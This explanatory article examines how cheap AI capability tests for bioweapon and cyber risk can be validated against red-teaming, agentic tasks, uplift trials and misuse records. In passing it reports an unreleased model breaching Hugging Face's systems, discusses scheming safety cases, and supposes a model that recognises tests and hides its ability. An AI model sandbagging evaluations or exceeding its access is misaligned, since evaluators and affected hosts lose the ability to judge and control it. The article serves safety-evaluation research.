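# Validating Cheap AI Capability Tests Against Stronger Evidence of Potential Harm

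## What capability proxies are and why their scores need checking

A capability proxy is a cheap, repeatable test whose score stands in for an AI model's ability to cause serious harm or help a person do so. AI companies and government institutes run these tests on new models before release to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack the computers that run a power grid, or speed up AI research so much that its developers lose control of the result. They usually treat a low score as a reason to release the model without special protections and a high score as a reason to add them.

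Capability proxies work only if their scores track what would happen outside the test. Researchers can check this by comparing the scores with more realistic evidence: specialists probing a model by hand for dangerous capabilities (expert red-teaming), long tasks that the model carries out with tools, controlled trials with human participants, and records of actual misuse. All of these cost far more than rerunning an automated test, so good comparisons are scarce.

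### Why nobody tests the harmful task itself

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A direct test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen capable of harm on that scale would have to let novices try, and any who succeeded would have a dangerous pathogen.

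The law prevents other tests. Breaking into a hospital's network without permission is a crime, whatever the motive. OpenAI notes that much of the expertise needed to develop nuclear weapons is classified, so nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

Even harmless versions of the task are expensive and slow to test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that asked 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work through steps that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which laboratories routinely use to carry genes into cells. The trial took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models before it ended, and the results came out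 about six months after the last session. A company that wants an answer before next month's release cannot wait that long, and OpenAI says it is building automated tests because the pace of releases is increasing.

So developers test related abilities instead. The simplest proxies are question sets. The Virology Capabilities Test, which virology experts wrote and reviewed, covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot failed experiments, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

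Other proxies are short agentic tasks, in which the model runs commands and uses software instead of only answering questions. The usual one in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise that the model solves by finding a hidden string. Simulated environments are more elaborate. A cyber range, for example, is a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt a multi-step attack without touching real machines. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and examine both the information a model can give and its ability to use tools, for instance to order precursor materials online.

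Every proxy leaves something out. A question set involves no pipette, and a capture-the-flag task usually has no defender watching the network.

### The inability argument

A developer that releases a model because it scored low is arguing that the model is safe to deploy because it lacks the capability the harm requires. This is called an inability argument, and it has three steps.

1. The model scores low on the proxy.
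2. Therefore the model lacks the capability.
3. Therefore the model will not cause harm by this route.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out this reasoning in full for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have long written them. An inability argument, that the model can't do the harm, is the simplest kind. It holds even if the model has no safeguards, whereas a "control" argument relies on the safeguards and a "trustworthiness" argument relies on the model behaving well despite being able to do harm. According to Goemans and colleagues, developers in 2024 relied largely on inability, often without spelling it out. OpenAI likewise said in April 2025 that it had until then considered its models safe to release because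 of their own limitations.

Under the template, a developer first describes a way the harm could happen, such as a model letting a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer picks the least demanding scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones. The developer then chooses tasks that represent the capability, here a suite of capture-the-flag exercises. Finally, an evaluation should show that the model cannot lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level on those tasks.

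Both inferences can fail. Inferring the absence of harm from a missing capability assumes that the harm requires that capability, which people can dispute without looking at test scores. For example, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because such harm would require both top human-level stealth and an awareness of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers responded with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

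Reasoning about attackers cannot establish whether a low score means that the model lacks a capability. Goemans and colleagues call this step "substitution", in which the developer replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about a task suite. The replacement is sound only if the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. Goemans and colleagues include this assumption in the argument as a claim that needs its own evidence, from expert judgement or baseline experiments. It may be false because the tasks test the wrong skill, the testers prompted the model badly, or a person working with the model can do what the model alone cannot.

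The reviewers of DeepMind's case asked how strongly a test result supports the claim of inability, which is a matter of how much more expected the result is if the claim is true. Bayes' rule puts this in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{capable}\mid\text{low score})}{P(\text{incapable}\mid\text{low score})}=\frac{P(\text{capable})}{P(\text{incapable})}\times\frac{P(\text{low score}\mid\text{capable})}{P(\text{low score}\mid\text{incapable})}$$

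In a hypothetical example, a model has an estimated 50% chance of having the capability before the test, and incapable models score low 90% of the time. If capable models score low only 10% of the time, a low score reduces the chance that the model is capable to 10%. If weak prompting makes capable models score low 60% of the time, a low score reduces that chance only to 40%, so it is poor grounds for releasing the model.

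The most important figure is how often a capable model scores low. The test results don't include it, so someone has to estimate it from models whose real ability they know by other means. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the two reviewers who took a similar approach to weighing DeepMind's evidence valued the discipline of the exercise but found its outputs "not directly useful".

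### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's April 2025 framework provides for such checking. It tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two capability thresholds in each, High and Critical, which are defined by real-world effects. For example, a model reaches High in biology if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what 2021 tools offered. Automated tests can't measure this help directly, so OpenAI splits its capability evaluations into two tiers.

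*Scalable evaluations* are automated tests of "proxies that approximate whether a capability threshold has been crossed". Each has an *indicative threshold*, a level of performance that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. Every model the framework covers goes through the whole suite before deployment.

*Deep dives* gather further evidence to validate what the scalable evaluations found. They can include expert red-teaming, expert consultations, and expensive third-party studies, such as work in a biological laboratory.

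The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. Low scores on the scalable evaluations can be enough for it to decide that the model has not crossed one.

The word "validate" has two meanings here. In the framework, a deep dive supports a finding about whether a model has crossed a threshold, while OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says deep dives ensure that the automated tests are "measuring the right things". A red team may confirm the finding for one model without showing that the same score would mean the same thing for its successor. The framework's section on measurement sets no fixed schedule for deep dives and no standard for how closely their results must agree with those of the automated tests. Since the advisory group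 requests a deep dive when it wants more evidence, most will probably go to models near a threshold, and few will check the low scores that inability arguments depend on.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the substance of this design but drops the name "deep dives". Scalable evaluations of proxies still come first, followed by expert red-teaming and resource-intensive outside tests to validate them. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

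OpenAI is now working on a larger revision. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite the same day. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases and a safety review at each stage of development. The company was still using the old levels that month, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (5 November 2026) shows. No third version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the definitions of April 2025 stand.

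### Terms for comparing scores with outcomes

The *criterion* is the more realistic outcome that a proxy score should predict. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, it was whether a participant completed three laboratory tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. This criterion is still a stand-in, because participants did the tasks as separate exercises in a laboratory that someone else had stocked, but it is a much closer one than a proxy score.

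An *anchor study* is an expensive, realistic study that provides one data point on how proxy scores relate to outcomes. The same trial is an example, because it links the test scores of models available in mid-2025 to an observed effect on novices.

That trial measured *uplift*, which is how much better people perform with access to an AI model than people who have only the usual tools. If 30 of 100 novices finish a task with a model and 20 of 100 finish it with a search engine alone, the uplift is ten percentage points. An uplift trial is a study, usually randomized, that makes this comparison.

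*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and effort that bring out what a model can do. OpenAI, for instance, tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its highest settings and the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability its users claim it measures. A test of laboratory troubleshooting would lack construct validity if models could pass it by recalling published answers. *Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts the criterion for models or settings outside the data used to relate the two. Researchers who related virology scores to trial results for 2025 models could check predictive validity by forecasting the result of a trial of a 2027 model before running it. A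 test can have high construct validity and low predictive validity. For example, a virology test may accurately measure what a model knows even though novices get little help from the model.

*Rule-out* means using a score to conclude that a dangerous capability is absent, and *rule-in* means using it to conclude that the capability is present. A developer may be unable to rule a capability out before it has enough evidence to rule it in. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its model Astra. It ruled the capability in only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. Some tests serve only one of these purposes. If an exercise is so basic that any dangerous model would pass it, failing is good evidence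 that a model lacks the capability, but passing proves very little.

In virology, a proxy and its criterion have already given different results. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Leading models had overtaken experts on biology benchmarks of this kind by the time of the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet 5.2% of the novices with access to models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference was not significant, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real gain. The high scores suggested more help for novices than the trial could detect. An inability argument fails in the opposite case, where a model scores low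 but has the capability, and a trial of high-scoring models can't show how often that happens.

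## Stating what a proxy score is meant to predict

Before a test score can be validated, someone has to write down what it predicts outside the test, in enough detail that a laboratory trial could contradict the prediction. "The model scores above experts on a virology test" is not enough, because it describes only the test result.

Developers have tended to skip this step. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with leading models in spring 2025. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, yet none gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions about chemical and biological capabilities.

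Reed and colleagues judged the reports against STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under STREAM, a developer states which results would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered those conditions with a credible outsider before testing. In STREAM's sample answer, a developer commits to raising a model's risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. One of the five is a gain of at least 30 percentage points in novices' performance, a figure that a trial can contradict.

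### The parts of a claim

A claim that can fail names an actor, an outcome, a comparison, the elicitation and the kind of prediction.

The actor might be a novice, a trained scientist, or the model itself working as an autonomous agent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that many mentioned "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor. Magic's policy described an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing power and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes of the actor before a test begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

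The predicted outcome has to be something an observer can record by a set date, such as "produces a virus that infects cells in a dish by week eight." An outcome like "gets meaningful help" has to be defined with a number before an observer can record it.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools, people with the model, and the model alone. Testing the model alone shows whether people added anything to its output or merely passed it on. They calculate uplift by dividing performance with the model by performance without it, which can be misleading when the baseline is high. In a trial of its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold gain, and the group with only the internet scored 25%. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the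 risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether a model would therefore have to raise people's scores to 125%, which would be impossible if scores were capped at 100%.

The claim should specify how testers elicit the model's capabilities, because that choice also involves assumptions about the attacker. Zhang asks whether testers should count a success in five attempts or in a hundred, which depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

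The last part, the kind of prediction, can be a ranking of models, the crossing of a threshold, or the size of an effect. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a test, and novices who use them finish a laboratory task 5%, 6% and 7% of the time. The test ranks the models correctly. But a developer who predicted that a fifth of novices would finish with any model scoring above 50% would be wrong about both models above that score, and one who predicted a 20-point rise in completion from the weakest model to the strongest would be wrong by 18 points.

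A test can also show correctly that models have passed a threshold but fail to rank them. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that asked for one correct answer per question. Reed and colleagues write that when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had the models select every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. If the danger began at a level that both models had passed, the easier version would have flagged both, but it couldn't have shown which was stronger.

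Predicting the amount of uplift is the most demanding use of a proxy score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression from benchmark scores to the uplift measured in past trials, then using it to estimate uplift for each new version of a model. Human trials would serve as spot checks and as follow-up for any forecast above a set limit. This works only if the scores track how much people gain, because a correct ranking alone gives no forecast to compare with the limit.

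### The chain from score to harm

Between a score and a death there are at least five links, and each needs a different observation.

| Link | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The model knows how to do the task | Experts write new questions, in more than one format, and mark the answers |
| The user obtains the knowledge | Novices question the model themselves, and experts compare what they come away with to what the model can produce alone |
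| The user acts on it | Observers or computer logs record whether people attempt the step as advised |
| The action succeeds | Laboratory measurements, or control of a target machine, compared with a group that lacked the model |
| Harm follows | No ethical experiment can test this, which leaves records of past attacks and expert judgement about the remaining obstacles |

For an autonomous agent, the second and third links merge because the model acts on its own knowledge. The evidence then comes from logs of the model's commands instead of observations of a user.

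Most of the biology tests that developers reported in 2025 examined the first link. Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies and counted how many of their evaluations were benchmarks, meaning closed questions that a computer marks. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the evaluations at Anthropic (four of ten for Claude Opus 4), 50% at OpenAI (two of four for o3 and o4-mini) and 80% at Google DeepMind (four of five for Gemini 2.5 Pro). These totals are so small that one extra test would change the percentages a lot. Ho and Berg found no published biorisk evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

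Ho and Berg named two obstacles that these evaluations barely addressed. One is physical skill that people learn only by doing, which a text-based test can't measure. The other is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. They didn't consider either objection decisive, since virologists don't rate physical skill far above other barriers and plenty of people already have laboratory access. The trial by Hong and colleagues, published the following year, tested physical skill and so covered the fourth link.

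It is tempting to test each link separately and multiply the results. Write $K$, $O$, $A$, $S$ and $H$ for the five links in order. The probability that harm comes about through the whole chain is

$$P(K)\,P(O\mid K)\,P(A\mid K,O)\,P(S\mid K,O,A)\,P(H\mid K,O,A,S)$$

Every term after the first is conditional on everything before it. A study of how often novices succeed when they follow written advice estimates $P(S\mid A)$ averaged over the advice used in the study, but the term in the chain is the success rate for advice from this model.

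Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes two ways such a chain can fail even when every study in it is sound. The first is a mismatch between consecutive studies, which Reynolds says must match in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A question set given to a bare model in March and a novice trial of a chat product in October differ in all five.

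The second break is harder to spot because everything on that list matches. Reynolds imagines lawyers who catch 90% of the defects in drafts by several AI systems. If the best systems mostly make the kind of error that lawyers overlook, the 90% figure overstates how well review works for those systems. Similarly, in a laboratory, a stronger model might make fewer but more plausible mistakes, so novices would catch a smaller share of them than they did with its predecessor.

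### From "above experts" to a claim about novices

Here is one way to turn the virology score into a prediction:

> If a model scores above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, then the share of novices who complete a harmless virus-production workflow within eight weeks will be at least 15 percentage points higher among those who use the model through a chat interface, after a short lesson in prompting, than among those who have only the internet.

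This claim sets a threshold for the score and a minimum size for the effect. The trial by Hong and colleagues nearly matches the claim's conditions. A rough calculation from its completion rates (5.2% with models, 6.6% without) gives a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to +7 percentage points for the difference, which contradicts the claim. The minimum chosen matters as much as the wording, because the same interval would not have contradicted a claim of five points.

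The score alone implies none of this. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the general point as a formula, $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$: a measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$. Here the assumptions include at least these:

- The model works the problems out, instead of recalling published answers or eliminating unlikely options.
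- Novices can notice that an experiment has failed and describe how. On the test, the model receives a description that an expert wrote.
- Novices can tell the model's good advice from its bad advice.
- Novices fail mainly because they lack knowledge, and much less because they lack manual skill or patience.
- The internet doesn't already offer the same help.
- A model starts to help novices at about the point where it beats experts on questions. This one is easy to miss, because the expert average looks like a natural cut-off. It is a fact about experts, and a novice might need much less help than that, or much more.
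- The relation holds for models released after the ones in the trial.

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers gather evidence for and against each assumption, then narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. If novices cannot describe their failed experiments, for example, the claim might hold only for trained scientists.

### Justifying a harmless task

The workflow in this claim is harmless, so a further assumption is that uplift on it resembles uplift on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to argue for this with numbers. Researchers rate both tasks on the same list of features. The illustration has 18 of them: four cognitive (such as complexity and expertise), six for fields of knowledge, four for resources (such as tools and coordination) and four for risk (such as detectability and potential scale). On feature $k$, the proxy gets a rating $a_k$ and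 the target a rating $b_k$, and a weight $w_k$ reflects how much that feature matters in the field. The similarity of the two tasks is

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k a_k b_k}{\left|\sum_k w_k a_k\right|\left|\sum_k w_k b_k\right|}$$

The top of the fraction is large when both tasks rate highly on the features with the most weight. Researchers then measure uplift on both tasks in many pairs and fit a curve that converts similarity into the probability that one task is a valid proxy for the other:

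$$P(\text{valid}\mid S)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_0-\beta_1 S}}$$

In the worked example, the proxy is designing a protocol to make a benign protein from mail-order materials, and the target is writing a plan to acquire biological materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. The similarity is 0.78, and the probability of validity is 0.88.

Vaccaro and colleagues chose $\beta_0=0.75$ and $\beta_1=1.59$ to illustrate the method, so these numbers are not evidence for the proxy. With those values, even a pair of tasks with zero similarity would have a 68% chance of being valid. The threshold for "valid" is also low. A correlation of 0.25 is enough, which means that uplift on the proxy can account for as little as 6% of the variation in uplift on the target, while the threshold in the main text is 25%. The similarity formula, as printed, also depends on the scale of the weights, so doubling every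 weight halves the result.

The ratings are more informative. The two tasks differ by at most 0.2 on each of the first 14 features and by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four risk features. A safe stand-in should show roughly this pattern, but the similarity score then depends heavily on the weight given to the risk features, and nobody has yet worked out what that should be.

A harder problem is that fitting the curve requires measuring uplift on target tasks, and nobody can run the target tasks that matter. Vaccaro and colleagues would first show that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks, and only then extend it to more distant ones. The final step to the harmful task is still an extrapolation. Unlike an appeal to "realistic" tasks, the method at least requires researchers to list how the proxy differs from the harmful task.

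### Why ruling out and ruling in need different evidence

A wrong rule-in costs money, causes delay, and keeps legitimate biologists or security researchers from using the model. A wrong rule-out could lead to thousands of deaths, and the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards if it has published the weights for anyone to download.

These costs determine how sure a developer needs to be. If $p$ is the probability that the model has the capability, releasing it without protections has the lower expected cost only when

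$$\frac{p}{1-p}<\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Then $p$ has to be below about 1%. Take again a model with a 50% chance of being capable before the test, and a test on which incapable models score low 90% of the time. A low score justifies release only if capable models score low less than 0.9% of the time. To establish that by counting, with 95% confidence, testers would need to find no low scores among about 330 models known to be capable, which is far more than exist.

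So a rule-out has to rest mostly on the argument that anyone able to do the harmful thing could also pass the test. For example, the sample answer in STREAM treats a score below 60%, the level of an undergraduate in science or engineering, as strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than helping at a laboratory bench. A score of 60% or more counts as only minor evidence for the skill and calls for further tests. The argument also needs evidence of thorough elicitation.

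Difficult tests are poorly suited to this purpose. Expert virologists answer most questions on the Virology Capabilities Test incorrectly, even in their own specialities, so a model could score low and still know as much as a professional virologist.

To conclude that a model poses a risk, evaluators also need evidence that its knowledge helps people succeed at the harmful task. Uplift trials test this.

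Experts seem to disagree about whether tests can show that a system is dangerous or that it is safe. Ho and Berg hold that a low score on biology benchmarks is a good sign and a high one "highly ambiguous", and SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* likewise defends such tests partly because they help rule capabilities out. By contrast, Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Much of this conflict arises because the two sides have different tests in mind. A model that breaks into a realistic network has demonstrated the capability, while one that fails may only have had poor prompts. A high score on virology questions demonstrates knowledge of virology, which is still four links short of harm.

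The asymmetry between misses and false alarms also matters when designing trials. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. This standard is stricter than that of most existing studies, but it sets both error rates at 5%. If misses do far more harm, a trial should probably tolerate more false alarms. They also want anyone who claims that a model gives no dangerous uplift to show that the effect lies within bounds set in advance, since finding no significant difference isn't enough. Based on the rough interval above, the trial by Hong and colleagues would meet a bound of 15 percentage points but not one of five.

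Anthropic, like OpenAI with Astra, has had a model that fell between the two conclusions. In May 2025 it applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards, to Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified, although they found no strong evidence that such models could enable amateurs to make weapons. According to Zhang, Anthropic was warning by February 2026 that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out that a model had reached its next threshold, which concerns better-resourced groups.

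## Choosing the stronger evidence and counting its cost

After a developer writes down what a score predicts, someone has to choose evidence that could prove the prediction wrong. The four main kinds of evidence cover different steps between a score and harm.

| Criterion | What it observes | Links it covers | Cost | Time | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | What specialists can draw out of the model by hand | The model's knowledge, and whether an expert can obtain it | Seldom public | Has to fit between the end of training and release, often days or a few weeks | Experts ask better questions than novices do, and there is usually no group without the model |
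| Long agentic tasks | What the model does alone, with tools | Knowledge, action and success, with no human user | Seldom public | Slow to build, quick to rerun | The setting is simpler than the real one, and weak prompting can hide ability |
| Uplift trials | What people achieve with and without the model | Whether users obtain the knowledge, act on it and succeed | $1.9 million for the largest laboratory trial | Eight weeks of sessions, after long preparation | Too few participants, unpractised users, or models that are old by the time results appear |
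| Observed misuse | Real attempts | All five links, in principle | Nothing to stage, but people have already suffered any harm | No schedule, and investigations can take years | The attacker might have managed without AI, and a lack of known cases proves little |

### Matching the evidence to the prediction

The choice of stronger evidence depends mostly on who or what is predicted to cause the harm. If a model might attack networks on its own, a long agentic task lets evaluators observe nearly the whole attack, and human participants would only make the result harder to interpret. When the concern is a novice using a chatbot, only an uplift trial shows whether the novice makes progress. A virologist who questions the model by hand can't show this, because the virologist already knows what to ask and when to distrust the answer.

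Red-teaming is most useful for checking low scores. An expert who gets a dangerous capability out of a model that scored low has shown, without a control group, that the score was wrong. If the experts fail, how much their failure supports the low score depends on how hard they tried.

Developers can't commission records of misuse in time for a release. Cybersecurity already has incidents to study, such as the breach of Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model, but biology has far less to study. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported in October 2026 that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. That doesn't establish how often people have attempted such projects with a chatbot's help.

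SecureBio ranks the evidence on biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments, including lessons from failed weapons programmes and interviews with experts, are at the bottom. Above them are evaluations, then real-world uplift studies, and finally AI-enabled incidents and near misses. Demonstrations, such as an alarming chat transcript, have no tier because SecureBio regards them as a way to present evidence gathered by other means.

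Even the top tier of evidence might be inconclusive. SecureBio guesses that the first attackers to use AI will be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help, so investigators would struggle to prove that the AI made the difference. The investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters and of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, took years even though investigators didn't have to work out whether AI had helped.

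The evaluation tier includes multiple-choice exams, agentic tasks in simulated research environments, and questioning by experts over many turns. So two of the four criteria in the table belong to the same tier as the proxies they are supposed to check, and they can share the proxies' faults. For example, a model that recognises tests and conceals its ability could score low on a question set and then fail a long agentic task for the same reason. The two results would agree, but both would understate its ability. An uplift trial is less exposed to this problem because the model is answering ordinary questions from people at a laboratory bench, although it could still recognise the experiment.

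Some researchers try to narrow the gap by making the proxy more realistic. *LABBench2* (2026) reworks LAB-Bench, an older set of biology research questions, so that models have to write out their answers and often find or read files first. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model. Such a large drop from changing how the questions work suggests that scores on the older set overstated the models' abilities, but it doesn't show which version better predicts laboratory results. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for planning DNA assembly, acknowledges that it does not directly measure whether models improve experimental results.

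### What the studies cost

SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study large enough to detect the effect it tests for costs millions. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what the benchmark cost to develop.

Actual budgets overlap more than those ranges suggest. A staff member at METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped lead the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. It puts the cost of the LAB-Bench benchmark at $2.9 million, about 50% more than the trial, and estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, another benchmark, cost $0.4 million.

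METR adds that models beat most benchmarks within months, which makes the annual costs even more comparable. This is fair if the benchmark is meant to show that models are still worse than experts. It seems less fair if the benchmark is used to compare one model with the next, because a benchmark that models have beaten can still show differences between them, and SecureBio notes that most benchmarks last a few model generations. A developer can run the same questions on the next ten models, whereas a trial needs new participants each time.

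The $1.9 million comes to about $12,400 per participant, and the trial was still too small. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a rough calculation, a 90% chance of detecting that doubling, from 6.6% of people finishing to about 12%, would take some 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many. METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the total would grow by a smaller factor, but it would probably still reach several million dollars.

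These accounts put no price on expert red-teaming or long agentic tasks, so a developer can't yet compare all four criteria by cost.

METR sees a shortage of skilled staff, particularly people who can run the operation, as a bigger obstacle to more trials than money. The trial took four dedicated staff over a year. They had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit the novices before the sessions began. During the sessions the two groups worked in separate rooms, and two coordinators carried samples to assessors who didn't know which participants had used a model. Afterwards someone had to search hundreds of pages of chat logs for places where a model gave wrong advice.

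Funding for trials may be getting easier to obtain. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, thanks Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers. In 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Some of that money is for using AI to develop medicines, so it is unclear how much is available for trials.

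Trials are also slow, which is harder to fix with money. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes running trials on a separate schedule, about every six months, and using them to validate the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. SecureBio expects safety researchers to manage perhaps one trial a year.

The proposal depends on the company being able to tighten safeguards after release. If a trial reveals a problem three months later, a company that hosts its own model can do this, but one that has published the weights can't. Even for hosted models, METR wants the safeguards developed and tested before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build.

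Results also go out of date at different rates. A reader who commented on SecureBio's post pointed out that if models only get more capable, a model's successor presumably gives at least as much uplift. A positive result would then stay valid for years, but a null result would hold only until the next release. The assumption can fail if a later model refuses more requests or its makers drop relevant training data, but the asymmetry seems right. This is a problem for inability arguments, which depend on null results.

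Novices were also easier to study. METR expects trials of expert teams working on new weapon designs to be substantially harder, because experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight. If SecureBio is right that people with some skill are more likely offenders than novices, the trials that are easiest to run test the group that is less of a concern.

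### What people who run uplift studies find hard

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. (An RCT is a randomized controlled trial.) Only one of them worked at an AI company, despite several attempts to reach more. The interviews took place between July and August 2025 and covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology. The median study had 110 participants. Three of the studies were unlikely ever to be made public, for security or commercial reasons.

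An AI system can change while it is being studied, a problem that Paskov and colleagues consider peculiar to AI. One interviewee, who worked on cybersecurity, described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, when the team no longer had access to the earlier version. If only some participants get the new version, they no longer all receive the same treatment. If everyone switches at once, the comparison with the control group is still valid, but it measures the effect of a product that changed during the study. Hong and colleagues deliberately accepted this in their trial, where participants in the model group got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, a few days before the end.

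Keeping AI from the control group in an uplift study is also harder than withholding a drug in a clinical trial, because participants can open a chatbot at home and search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally. Excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions. Bonuses for success bring participants' motivation closer to a real attacker's, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

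Results also depend on how skilled the users are with AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, yet use of the models over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A trial like this measures what people can do with AI today. Safety decisions often depend on what people will do with the same model in a few years, once they are better at using it, and another interviewee complained that studies conflate the two questions.

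Finally, the baseline changes as AI enters ordinary software, because "the usual tools" come to include last year's models. Suppose each new generation raises novices' success by four percentage points over the one before. Trials that compare each new model with the previous one would each find a gain of only four points, even though the total gain after five generations is 20 points. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. OpenAI's threshold for biology avoids it by using the tools of 2021 as the baseline, but a study then needs a control group that works without tools most people now use every day.

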